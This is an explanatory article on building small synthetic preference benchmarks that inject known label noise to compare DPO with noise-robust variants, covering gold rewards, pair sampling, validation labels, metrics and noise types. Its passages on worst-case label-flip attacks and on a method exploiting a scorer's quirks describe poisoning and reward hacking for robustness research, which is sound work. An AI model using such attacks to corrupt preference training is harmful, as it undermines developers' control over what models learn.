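# Small Synthetic Preference Benchmarks: Designing Noise Tests for Alignment Methods and Judging Their Results

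## What these benchmarks are and what they are used to decide

A small synthetic preference benchmark is a controlled experiment for comparing alignment methods, which train a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. The designer chooses a scoring function, treats it as correct, and uses it to label pairs of responses, then deliberately makes a known share of the labels wrong. The designer trains a model on these labels with each method and checks how often each model agrees with the original scoring function. The usual baseline is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that now has some twenty variants, several of them meant for data with wrong labels.

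People mostly use such benchmarks to choose a method for the next training run, for example when a new variant scores one point higher than DPO on a small noisy benchmark. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each, and scored the results on school mathematics problems. Plain DPO averaged 49.76% correct answers, while two variants designed for robustness, RobustDPO and conservative DPO, averaged 50.89% and 50.72%. Li added no label errors, so this was not a noise test, but noise tests often produce a similar result, with a lead of about one point when scores vary by about two points between runs.

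The choice of method can also depend on how many of its labels a team thinks are wrong. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), plain DPO beat the robust methods when the labels were clean, and the paper's own variant came out ahead as the noise rose. The kind of error matters too. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives scores for DPO and a robust variant named Dr. DPO at five flip rates. Under random flips, Dr. DPO led at every rate, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. When the flips depended on the length of the responses, it led by 10.4 points at the second rate and trailed by 5 to 7 points at the last three. A team may also keep its method and clean the data instead. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 procedures for doing this.

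### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label that marks the better one. Most methods connect such labels to rewards through the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the reward, a number for how good a response is. The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the reward difference, which can be any number, into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

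DPO depends on that last property. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to raise the expected reward while keeping the model close to a reference model, normally the one from which training starts. The best possible model for that goal has a known formula, and solving the formula for the reward gives

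$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that this best model gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same response. The term $Z(x)$ is expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the best one. The DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the labels under that formula:

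$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, s_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, s_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. In each pair, $y_w$ is the response labelled the winner and $y_l$ the one labelled the loser. The weights adjusted in training are $\theta$, and $s_\theta(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable response $y$ is under the model in training than under the reference model. $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the model's margin in favour of the labelled winner, relative to the reference.

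Wrong labels do harm here because DPO weights each pair's update by how badly the model misorders the pair according to its label. Before the first update, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If the margin on a pair later reaches 2 in favour of the better response, the loss is 0.13 with a correct label and 2.13 with a flipped one. The update's weight is 0.12 with the correct label and about seven times as large, 0.88, with the flipped one. Noise-robust variants change the loss or its gradient to limit this damage.

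### Why designers make the data artificially

Wrong labels are common in practice. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, gathered published estimates and put the share of noisy pairs at 20 to 40%. Such estimates do not identify which pairs are mislabeled. To build a trusted set of 512 dialogue pairs, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) had three language models judge each pair and reversed the labels that all three disagreed with. This procedure is sensible, but all three models can make the same mistake on a pair.

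Many noise tests add errors to real labels without first correcting the errors already there. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, swaps between 0 and 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated responses, without relabelling the data beforehand, so 0% means only that no errors were added. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite an estimate of 25 to 30% noise for HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human judgements on dialogues. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at the start and an experimenter swaps a random tenth, some swaps correct old errors, and the total noise is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30%. The data labelled "10% noise" then has 30% noise, only five points more than the data labelled "0%". If the test labels come from the same source, a model that ranks every pair correctly would score 75%. Im and Li used a cleaner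 data set than HH-RLHF in their experiments for this reason.

The true reward, often called the gold reward, is the scoring function that the designer treats as correct. Because it produces the original labels, the designer knows every correct label, can flip as many as needed, and can calculate the noise rate by counting the share of training labels that disagree with the true reward. The test labels are left unflipped, so a natural score is clean preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the trained model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues used this set-up in one of their original tests, where a sentiment classifier provided the true reward by judging whether a continued film review was positive. They noted that nobody knows the true reward outside such a test, and they used GPT-4 as a judge for summaries and dialogue instead.

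Deliberately adding faults to labels is an older idea from robot control. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) was designed to compare methods that learn from a teacher's preferences between two clips of behaviour, on simulated walking and manipulation tasks. Human teachers were too slow for repeated tests, and no one has access to a person's reward function. Earlier work had used simulated teachers that never made mistakes. Real people do, so *B-Pref* gave its simulated teachers a range of human-like faults. Three years later, Gao and colleagues applied the design to language models, with faults better suited to text. They used an 11-billion-parameter model as the true reward and trained a much smaller model on the noisy labels.

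### What "small" covers, and why small experiments are attractive

"Small" can describe the model or the dataset. The smallest benchmarks contain no language model at all. Im and Li trained a linear model with two outputs on artificial points in 512 dimensions, using between 200 and 2,000 training samples. Other benchmarks use a real language model with fewer than about a billion parameters (Gao and colleagues used one with 770 million), or restrict the data to a few thousand pairs. The parameter limit is loose, and people interpret results from models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters in much the same way.

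Small synthetic benchmarks are attractive because they allow many runs, where a run is one complete training of one method. For a single set of curves, Im and Li crossed three losses with five kinds of data and 21 noise rates and repeated every combination 100 times, for a total of 31,500 runs, which is feasible for a linear model. When they moved to Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they used coarser steps in the noise rate and ten runs per combination. When each run takes little compute, a designer can also map out a method's settings instead of testing one of them. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a method that mixes scarce human labels with plentiful machine labels. It trains a separate model for each setting of the mixing weights, once with an unbiased source of machine labels and once with a biased one. Its largest experiment fine-tunes a model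 with 3 billion parameters.

Small language models are also affordable. Li's study used about 240 runs and cost roughly $705 in computing, or about $3 a run. At that price, a university group can repeat an experiment often enough to measure how much its results vary, which it could hardly afford to do with a frontier model.

### Mean, standard deviation, standard error, confidence interval

Experiments need to be repeated because two runs of the same method with different seeds rarely give the same score. A seed is a number that fixes one or more of the random choices, such as the order of the data or which labels to flip. In *Learning Where It Matters*, for example, DPO's accuracy rises from 62.3% to 62.9% between the second and third rates of random label flips. Extra wrong labels should not help, so the rise is probably due to chance, and a half-point difference between two methods in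 that table could be too.

Four terms describe this variation. The mean is the average score over the runs. The standard deviation is the typical distance of a single run from that mean. The standard error is the uncertainty of the mean, and it shrinks as runs accumulate, while the standard deviation approaches the method's true spread. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the standard error. If one repeated the whole experiment many times, 95% of the ranges computed this way would contain the true mean. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, makes the same distinction between spread and precision.

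Suppose four runs of one method score 71, 73, 73 and 75. The mean is 73, the standard deviation is about 1.6 and the standard error is about 0.8. With so few runs, the 95% interval is wide, from 70.4 to 75.6. One author might correctly report this result as "73 ± 1.6" and another as "73 ± 0.8", so a "±" is of little use without an explanation. The tutorial *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* lists confusing the standard deviation with the standard error among the most common data-entry errors in medical reviews.

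### Three claims behind one results table

When method B scores one point above method A, a reader may take the result to support any of three claims, which require very different evidence.

The weakest claim is that B beat A in these runs. It only describes past results, so correct arithmetic and accurate records are enough to establish it. For example, RobustDPO averaged 1.1 points more than DPO in Li's five runs, whether or not that difference is statistically significant.

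The stronger claim that B would beat A on average over new runs of the same benchmark requires repeated runs with fresh seeds and an interval, or a test, for the difference between the two methods. Li reports a p-value of 0.44 for RobustDPO against DPO. If the two methods had the same true mean, a gap at least this large would still turn up in about 44% of such experiments. For conservative DPO the p-value is 0.49. Both figures should be read with some caution, because 12 of the 20 versions ended with identical training loss under all five seeds, which suggests that the seeds did not vary everything they should have. The five runs therefore give no good reason to switch away from DPO, but they do not show that the methods are equal, since so few runs could easily miss a real advantage of one point. Someone who has to decide today can choose by cost and simplicity.

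It also matters whether "new runs" include newly flipped labels. *PLC-DPO* gives every method the same corrupted data at a given noise rate, which is fair to the methods. But if all the runs of an experiment share one set of flipped labels, their average describes results for that set, and a claim about random flips in general needs several sets.

Most readers want the strongest claim, that B is better for large models and human labels. Establishing it requires runs on larger models and on labels with human-like errors, since more seeds on the small benchmark only make the answer about that benchmark more precise. Li's results show that rankings can change with model size. Among five methods that train on fixed data, SimPO came last at 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.7%, and first at 7 billion, with 85.8%. Each score at 7 billion comes from a single run, but such a large reversal is hard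 to attribute to chance. *DeDPO* (2026), a study of image generators, compares two sources of label error at the same noise rate. A vision-language model agreed with human choices on 80% of pairs, so the experimenters also flipped 20% of the human labels at random. They found that the model's errors were systematically biased, so a method that handles random flips well still needs to be tested on the model's labels.

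## Choosing the true reward, the response pairs and the score

Before adding any noise, a benchmark's designer has to choose the true reward, which defines what makes one response better than another. It can be a formula, a trained reward model, or a program that checks answers. This choice determines what a "response" is, how far apart two responses can be, and whether the designer can score new text from a trained model.

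### A formula

Frankel and colleagues first tried their method on a problem small enough to analyse by hand. Each response is a list of 20 numbers, which the program draws from a standard normal distribution. The true reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with random weights $w^*$ that change from trial to trial:

$$r^*(x) = w^* \cdot x = \sum_{j=1}^{20} w^*_j\, x_j$$

A simulated annotator prefers $x_1$ to $x_2$ when the reward gap plus some Gaussian noise is positive:

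$$r^*(x_1) - r^*(x_2) + \epsilon > 0, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 0.5^2)$$

The annotator labels only 50 pairs. A cheaper source, the "teacher", labels another 5,000 with the weights $w^* + \mu v$, where $v$ is a random direction of length 1. At $\mu = 0$ the teacher makes no mistakes. As $\mu$ rises to 1, the teacher's weights move away from the true ones, so its mistakes all favour the same wrong features. Each method trains a linear model on these labels, and the labels for the 10,000 test pairs come directly from the true reward formula. The experiment runs 25 trials at each of six values of $\mu$, and each trial uses new weights, a new direction and new pairs.

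The share of flipped labels can be calculated from the reward weights and the size of the noise. The weights have a combined length of about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$, so the reward gap between two random responses has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2} \times 4.5 \approx 6.3$. Noise of 0.5 rarely reverses gaps of that size. If the gaps and the noise are normally distributed, the share of flipped labels is $\arctan(0.5/6.3)/\pi$, or about 2.5%. The paper describes roughly 30% of pairs as "ambiguous", which readers could mistake for the noise rate. By the same calculation, the teacher's error rate is about 7% when its bias is largest. The experiment therefore tests mild noise, well below the 20 to 40% that people report for real preference data.

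A formula makes the learning problem unrealistically simple. The trained model here is linear, like the reward, so it can represent the true reward exactly, and only scarce or faulty labels can lead it astray. A language model may not be able to represent the true reward exactly. There is also no text, so the designer cannot study a model that learns to prefer long or confident answers, or judge what a trained model writes.

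### A trained reward model

With real text, a trained model can supply the true reward. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the scorer and the model in training both came from T5, a family of Google language models, and the scorer was about 14 times as large. They built the data in four steps, once for summaries of Reddit posts and once for helpful dialogue:

1. They trained the 11-billion-parameter scorer on the human preference pairs in each dataset. It gives any response a single number.
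2. They fine-tuned the 770-million-parameter model on example responses, which gave them a starting point for DPO.
3. For each prompt they sampled eight responses from this starting model and grouped them at random into four pairs.
4. The scorer labelled each pair, and a noise rule then made some of the labels wrong.

The human labels are not used after the second step. The designer can also use the scorer to judge what the model writes after training. With two scorers, the designer can change the true reward gradually by blending them. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) built two reward functions for text about emotions and blended them as $\alpha r_1 + (1-\alpha) r_2$ to test how methods perform when preferences at test time differ from those in training.

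A trained scorer makes mistakes too, and the benchmark counts those mistakes as the truth. In published estimates collected by Gao and colleagues, reward models disagreed with reference labels on 21 to 27% of the Reddit summaries, and more often on some other datasets. Automatic judges can also disagree with each other. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared their reward model, UltraRM, with GPT-4.1-mini on 512 prompts and found 69% agreement, where chance would give 50%. These errors don't invalidate comparisons within the benchmark, because its noise rate is defined relative to the scorer's labels. But most people may reject a label that the benchmark treats as clean, and a method can win by learning the scorer's quirks. Neither problem can be detected from the results when the same scorer also judges the final text, as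 in Gao's experiments.

### A task with checkable answers

School mathematics does not need a trained scorer, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one. In the last experiment by Frankel and colleagues, the model wrote eight answers to each mathematics question. A correctness check scored the answers for 5 to 30% of the questions, and a less reliable reward model scored the rest. That experiment used reinforcement learning, but a designer can make preference pairs from the same material by matching a right answer with a wrong one.

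This kind of reward has the clearest meaning, although a check of the final answer also accepts faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right number. The reward takes only two values, so every usable pair has the same reward gap. The designer therefore cannot make some pairs close and others obvious, and a noise rule that depends on the gap flips every label with the same probability.

The questions that supply the pairs are also a biased sample. If the model solves a question with probability $p$, two independent answers form a usable pair with probability $2p(1-p)$. That is 50% for a question the model solves half the time and under 10% for one it solves 95% of the time. Most training pairs therefore come from questions of medium difficulty for that model, and a stronger model would produce a different set.

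### How pair sampling sets the difficulty

When the true reward comes from a formula or a trained scorer, the designer controls difficulty mainly through the choice of pairs. The closer two responses are in reward, the harder they are to rank. Random pairing, as in Gao's set-up, includes many pairs with similar rewards. Pairing the best of eight samples with the worst makes the benchmark much easier. If rewards are normally distributed, two random samples differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst of eight differ by 2.8.

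ABC-Align's synthetic experiment shows how much this can matter. Frankel and colleagues split the test pairs at the median reward gap and found that all the methods using teacher labels did about equally well on the easy half but differed on the hard half. This is because their formula gives a median gap of about 4.3, more than eight times the standard deviation of the annotator's noise, so practically every wrong annotator label falls on a hard pair. Even the most biased teacher almost never misjudges a gap that large. Its overall error rate is 7%, but its error rate is about 14% on hard pairs and almost zero on easy ones.

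Easy pairs mostly dilute the difference between methods. If half the test pairs are easy, and two methods tie on those but differ by four points on the hard ones, their combined scores differ by two points. It is still better to keep some easy pairs, because a method that starts to fail on obvious comparisons has a serious fault that the benchmark should be able to catch. The published results should include the distribution of reward gaps and report accuracy separately for small and large gaps.

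Dropping near-ties is riskier, because they are the pairs a careful annotator is most likely to mislabel. A benchmark without them has less of the problem that robust methods are supposed to solve. Designers may still want to drop them because the "correct" label for a near-tie seems arbitrary. Only exact ties have no correct label, and the designer should remove those.

### Clean labels for testing, noisy labels for tuning

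Jian and Yang flip a share of the training labels and leave the test set alone, as any noise test should. If random flips also reached a share $\eta$ of the test labels, a model with clean preference accuracy $a$ would score

$$a' = (1-\eta)\,a + \eta\,(1-a) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,a$$

With 30% of the test labels flipped, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 66%. The flips multiply every difference between methods by $1 - 2\eta = 0.4$, so a five-point lead shrinks to two points, but the methods keep the same order on average.

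When the errors follow a pattern, even the ranking of models can change. Suppose the noise rule always marks the longer response as preferred, which makes 20% of the labels wrong in both the training and test sets. A model that learned the true reward perfectly would score 80% on the test set, while one that learned the corrupted rule perfectly would score 100%.

Labels for tuning, by contrast, should be noisy. People usually hold out a validation set to decide when to stop training and to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as DPO's $\beta$ that training does not adjust. A team with noisy data has no clean labels for this set, even though a synthetic benchmark can easily supply them.

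Suppose plain DPO reaches 78% clean accuracy after one pass over the data and falls to 70% after three, as it starts to memorise flipped labels, while a robust variant stays at 77% throughout. DPO scores one point higher if the experimenter picks each method's best checkpoint on clean labels, but seven points lower if both methods run for the planned three passes. Selecting on clean labels picks a DPO checkpoint from before the memorisation sets in, so the clean validation set provides the protection against noise that the robust method was meant to provide.

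Clean validation labels can also favour the robust method. Many variants have a setting for the expected noise rate, and an experimenter who tunes it on clean labels has in effect given the method the true rate. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, rule out clean validation data. Their methods receive only the possibly corrupted labels and an upper limit on the number of flips. That limit is itself valuable information, and in the main experiment it is exactly the number of pairs they flipped, 48,000. They point out that too low a limit voids their guarantee, while too high a limit discards more good data.

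The sensible default is to corrupt the validation labels by the same rule as the training labels. For random flips below 50%, $a'$ rises whenever $a$ rises in the formula above, so the best checkpoint on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones, given enough pairs. At a noise rate of 30%, this takes more than six times as many pairs as with clean labels, because differences between checkpoints are 0.4 times as large. With patterned errors, noisy validation labels can lead to the wrong choice of checkpoint. A team would face the same problem in practice, so the benchmark should include it. If the intended users would have a small trusted set, every method should get the same one. The number of settings each method may try is a separate fairness question.

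### Preference accuracy and the quality of generated text

Clean preference accuracy takes the least compute to measure. For a DPO model, the experimenter only compares $s_\theta$ for the two responses in each held-out pair. This requires no text generation, so scoring thousands of test pairs takes little compute. Some variants, such as SimPO, use no reference model and rank responses differently, so a paper should state which ranking rule it used for each method.

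But people usually want a language model to write good responses, which is a different skill from ranking two given ones. To measure how well a model writes, an experimenter has the trained model answer new prompts and scores the answers with the true reward. The result can be an average reward or a win rate, the share of prompts on which the model's answer beats an opponent's.

Chittepu and colleagues provide the best evidence here on how the two kinds of score can disagree. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with several versions of DPO on UltraFeedback, using the difference between two responses' ratings as the true gap. Their method, DPO-PoP, adds labels that mark which of two preferences is stronger, and it requires the model to separate the stronger pair by a wider margin than the weaker one. One version represents every preference equally, while another compares preferences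 at random, which gives strong ones more influence. The win rate is measured against plain DPO, which had an accuracy of 71.2%.

| Method | Preference accuracy | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| DPO with the true gap as margin | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| DPO with each pair weighted by its true gap | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| DPO-PoP, equal representation | 80.0% | 57.8% |
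| DPO-PoP, random comparison | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The version with equal representation has the highest accuracy, by eight points, but produces worse text than the version with the lowest accuracy in the table. The two methods that use the true gap differ by only 0.2 points in accuracy but by 7.6 points in win rate. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the intervals on the win rates are about one point over six seeds.

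Part of the reason is that accuracy counts every pair equally. Suppose a test has 50 pairs with a reward gap of 0.2 and 50 with a gap of 3. Model A ranks 45 of the close pairs and 35 of the obvious pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 80%. Model B ranks 25 and 46 correctly, for 71%. If we add up the gaps each model gets right and subtract those it gets wrong, A's total is 68 and B's is 126, so B is much better at securing reward. Chittepu and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where the equal-representation version gained on weak preferences and lost on strong ones. Their explanation is incomplete, however, because weighting each pair by its true gap also favours strong preferences, and that method has the lowest win rate in the table.

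Another reason is that the DPO loss depends only on the difference between $s_\theta(y_w)$ and $s_\theta(y_l)$. If training lowers the first by 2 and the second by 5, the margin is 3 in favor of the better response, and the pair counts as correct. But the better response is now about seven times less probable than before training ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). The lost probability has gone to other responses, and the pairs may contain no information about them. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and accuracy on fixed pairs can't detect it.

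The table measures accuracy against UltraFeedback's ratings but win rate with UltraRM, a model trained on those ratings. Some of the disagreement between the two scores may come from this difference. A benchmark that used a single true reward for both would show whether it does. The result is probably not just an artifact of UltraRM, because random comparison also beat equal representation on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test with a language model as judge. The scores there were 14.2% and 12.3% after correction for response length.

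Accuracy is a reasonable score for every run in a benchmark with hundreds of runs, as long as the leading methods also get a generation test. Any claim that a method produces a better assistant needs the generation score.

### Distance from a model trained on clean data

Yang and colleagues use a different kind of score. They train plain DPO once on the uncorrupted data, call the result $\pi^*$, and measure how far each model trained on corrupted data ends up from it. For every test prompt they compare the probabilities that the two models give to a set of 100 candidate responses:

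$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_{y} \pi^*(y) \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

This Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0 when the two models match exactly and grows as they move apart. In one test, the experimenters flipped the 30% of pairs whose reversal would disturb training most. Plain DPO ended with a divergence of 0.155, and a variant that deletes such pairs ended with 0.018.

The score is well suited to measuring how much damage a method prevents, and it detects changes too small to alter any ranking. But it treats clean DPO as the ideal, so it penalizes a method that improves on clean DPO. Suppose clean DPO gives two candidate responses probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the first is truly better. A model at 60/40 is at a distance of 0.09 and a model at 95/5 is at 0.14, so the score ranks the 95/5 model last, although that model picks the better response most often.

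In this study, "clean" means only that the labels are the original ones from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset with no true reward to check them against. If those labels contain errors, $\pi^*$ has learned from them, and a method that ignored the errors would look worse. In a benchmark with a true reward, the designer can report this distance next to accuracy and see whether a model that moved away from clean DPO got better or worse.

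### Scores near the floor or the ceiling

Any of these scores can fail to separate methods if the benchmark is too easy or too hard. On pairs with balanced labels, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so if the noise is so strong that every method ends at 51 or 52%, the ranking is little evidence of which method is better. If every method scores near 100%, a better method can't score much higher than the rest.

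Averages can hide differences between methods well before they reach the limit. On Jian and Yang's emotion benchmark with a half-billion-parameter model, plain DPO scored 86.87% and their method 86.95% when the test data matched the training data. On the worst of the six groups of examples, DPO scored 77.78% and their method 85.12%. Scores for a single group are less certain because it contains fewer examples, but a reader who saw only the averages would have no reason to look for a difference.

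Win rates also flatten out near the top. Suppose a model's reward advantage over its opponent varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. If noise cuts the average advantage from 3 to 2, the win rate drops from 99.9% to 97.7%, but a cut from 1 to 0 lowers it from 84% to 50%. This may explain part of a result from Gao and colleagues. Ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The opponent was the weak starting model, so even a steady decline in reward would make the win rate fall slowly at first and steeply later. It is also possible that models tolerate moderate noise and then collapse. The average reward at each noise rate would help to distinguish these explanations.

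A short pilot can prevent most of these problems. The designer trains plain DPO once without noise and once at the highest planned severity. If both runs score above 95%, the test needs more pairs with small gaps. If the noisy run scores near 50%, the top severity is too high to be useful. For win rates, the simplest remedy is a stronger opponent. Chittepu's win rates lie between 53 and 63% because the opponent was plain DPO, and in that range the score is close to its most sensitive to changes in reward.

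## Choosing noise types and matching their severity

Once every pair has a correct label, the designer decides which labels to make wrong, and how many. A noise type is the rule that picks these labels. Its severity is how strongly the rule applies, stated where possible as a noise rate. Two training sets with the same noise rate can differ a lot in difficulty, because random errors largely cancel out, but when errors follow a pattern, the model learns that pattern.

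### Rules for making labels wrong

In the table, $g$ is the reward gap, meaning the true reward of the better response minus that of the worse one.

| Noise type | When the label is wrong | Failure it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | with probability $e$, for every pair | slips unrelated to the content |
| Close-call flips | with probability $\sigma(-g/\gamma)$ | a judge unsure between similar responses |
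| Gaussian reward error | when random errors in the two rewards outweigh $g$ | an imprecise reward model |
| Feature-tied flips | when a liking for an irrelevant feature, such as length, outweighs $g$ | a judge swayed by the wrong thing |
| Worst-case flips | for the $k$ pairs whose reversal does most damage | an attacker |
| One-sided labeller | with probability $\varepsilon_1$ if the first response is better, $\varepsilon_2$ if the second is | a judge who favours one position or source |

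Gao and colleagues used the first three. Their close-call rule is the Bradley-Terry formula with a temperature $\gamma$ that sets how unsure the judge is. At a gap of zero the label is wrong half the time, and at a gap of $3\gamma$ about 5% of the time. For Gaussian reward error, they disturb each response's reward and label the pair by the disturbed values:

$$r'(y) = r^*(y) + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \delta^2)$$

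The mean $\mu$ cancels in the comparison, so only $\delta$ matters. This rule makes reward models look somewhat better than they are, because it draws a new error for each response, whereas a real reward model tends to repeat a mistake on similar responses.

A judge who likes long answers needs a rule that includes length. In the simplest version, the label favours $y_1$ when

$$r^*(y_1) - r^*(y_2) + b\,(\ell_1 - \ell_2) > 0$$

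where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the two lengths and $b$ is the strength of the bias. A flawless judge would give exactly the same labels if the true reward were $r^* + b\ell$. The labels are therefore perfectly consistent with each other, and no method can tell from the labels alone that they are wrong.

Worst-case flips require an estimate of the damage each flip would do. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, derive a convenient one for DPO while analysing a robust variant of their own. Reversing a pair's label changes its contribution to the gradient by

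$$\beta\,\nabla_\theta\big[s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

This change doesn't depend on how well the model currently ranks the pair. An attacker can therefore look for $k$ pairs whose changes point in similar directions and add up to a large total. Yang and colleagues used this type of attack when they reversed the most disruptive 30% of their pairs.

The one-sided labeller comes from *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which gives the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality.

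### Short-sighted, skipping and tie-giving teachers

Two of the teachers that Lee and colleagues built for simulated robots in *B-Pref* fit the table. One flips 10% of labels at random, and the other follows the close-call rule. Three others have different faults. Every teacher compares two clips of behaviour by the rewards $r_t$ earned at each of $H$ steps.

- The short-sighted teacher compares $\sum_t 0.9^{\,H-t}\, r_t$ instead of the plain sum. A moment ten steps before the end counts only 35% as much as the last one.
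- The skipping teacher discards a pair when neither clip's total reward reaches a threshold.
- The tie-giving teacher answers "equal", recorded as (0.5, 0.5), when the totals differ by less than a threshold.

Lee and colleagues trained two algorithms with each teacher and reported 95% intervals over ten runs. Wrong labels from the random and close-call teachers often hurt performance. But on hard tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, the skipping and tie-giving teachers led to better results than the teacher with perfect labels.

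One plausible reason is that a perfect label on a near-tie overstates the difference between the two clips. If $m$ is the model's margin for the labelled winner, the usual loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ keeps falling as $m$ grows, so training keeps increasing the margin between two nearly equal clips. The loss for a tie, $-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-m)$, is lowest at $m = 0$. Whatever the reason, training on perfect labels does not set an upper limit on performance, so a method that beats it has not necessarily benefited from a bug.

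Gao and colleagues left these three teachers out of their language experiments, arguing that people don't judge a text by its last part and that annotators usually have to choose a winner. The first argument is convincing for a two-line summary but less so for a long answer that a tired rater skims. As for the second, teams that collect their own labels can allow ties and skips. A benchmark can test that choice, but separately from the noise settings, because a tie or a skip is not a wrong label and has no noise rate.

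### Why uniform flips only dilute the signal

Suppose judges without added noise prefer response A to response B with probability $p$. Uniform flips at rate $e$ change $p$ in the same way as flipped test labels change a measured accuracy:

$$p' = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides shows the effect on the signal, which is the distance from an even split:

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

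If the noise rate $e$ is below one half, the factor $1-2e$ is positive, so the majority still favours the same response. With $p = 80\%$, the noisy share is 68% at $e = 20\%$ and 56% at $e = 40\%$.

A smaller signal takes more data to detect. The random error in a share estimated from $n$ labels is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ when the split is fairly even, and flips barely change that. Keeping the same ratio of signal to error therefore requires $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels.

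| Noise rate | Signal left | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1× |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6× |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8× |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3× |
| 40% | 20% | 25× |
| 45% | 10% | 100× |

Im and Li derive the same factor in their theory of DPO and related losses. When good and bad examples are hard to separate, the required sample size grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$, up to logarithmic terms. When examples are easy to separate and plentiful, accuracy stays near its clean level over a wide range of noise rates. In both cases, accuracy falls almost linearly toward 50% as the noise rate approaches 50%.

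They found the same pattern with Llama models trained to show or avoid particular behaviours. Noise reduced accuracy less for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions". The model's internal representations of the two kinds of example were farther apart for the first behaviour. On both behaviours, the smallest of three models separated the examples least and lost accuracy soonest. The same noise rate can therefore be a harsher test for a small model than for a large one.

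The table also helps explain why Gao and colleagues saw performance fall much more steeply above 40% noise than below 30%. Going from 10% to 20% noise removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while going from 35% to 45% removes two thirds of it. Their trained models still beat the starting model on more than half the prompts at 45% noise, but they lost more often than they won at 50%, where the labels contain practically no information.

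### When most labels in a region are wrong

The argument for dilution fails when flips cluster. Suppose the designer flips 80% of the labels on one topic, which makes up a quarter of the data, and none elsewhere. The overall noise rate is 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, but on that topic $1-2e$ is −0.6. Where all judges would have preferred A, only 20% of the labels favor A, so the majority label is wrong and more data makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. A model that learns the majority label everywhere would score 75% on clean test labels, compared with 100% if the flips were uniform at the same 20% rate.

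This can happen only if the model can recognise the affected quarter. If the quarter were a random selection of pairs, the flips would act like uniform noise at 20%.

Length bias alone creates regions of the data where most labels are wrong. Suppose the reward gaps and length gaps are independent and normally distributed, and the bias is strong enough to make 20% of all labels wrong. When the worse response is longer by one standard deviation of the length gap, 53% of the labels are wrong, and at two standard deviations 85% are. A model that learned the biased labels perfectly would score 80% on clean labels, however much data it had.

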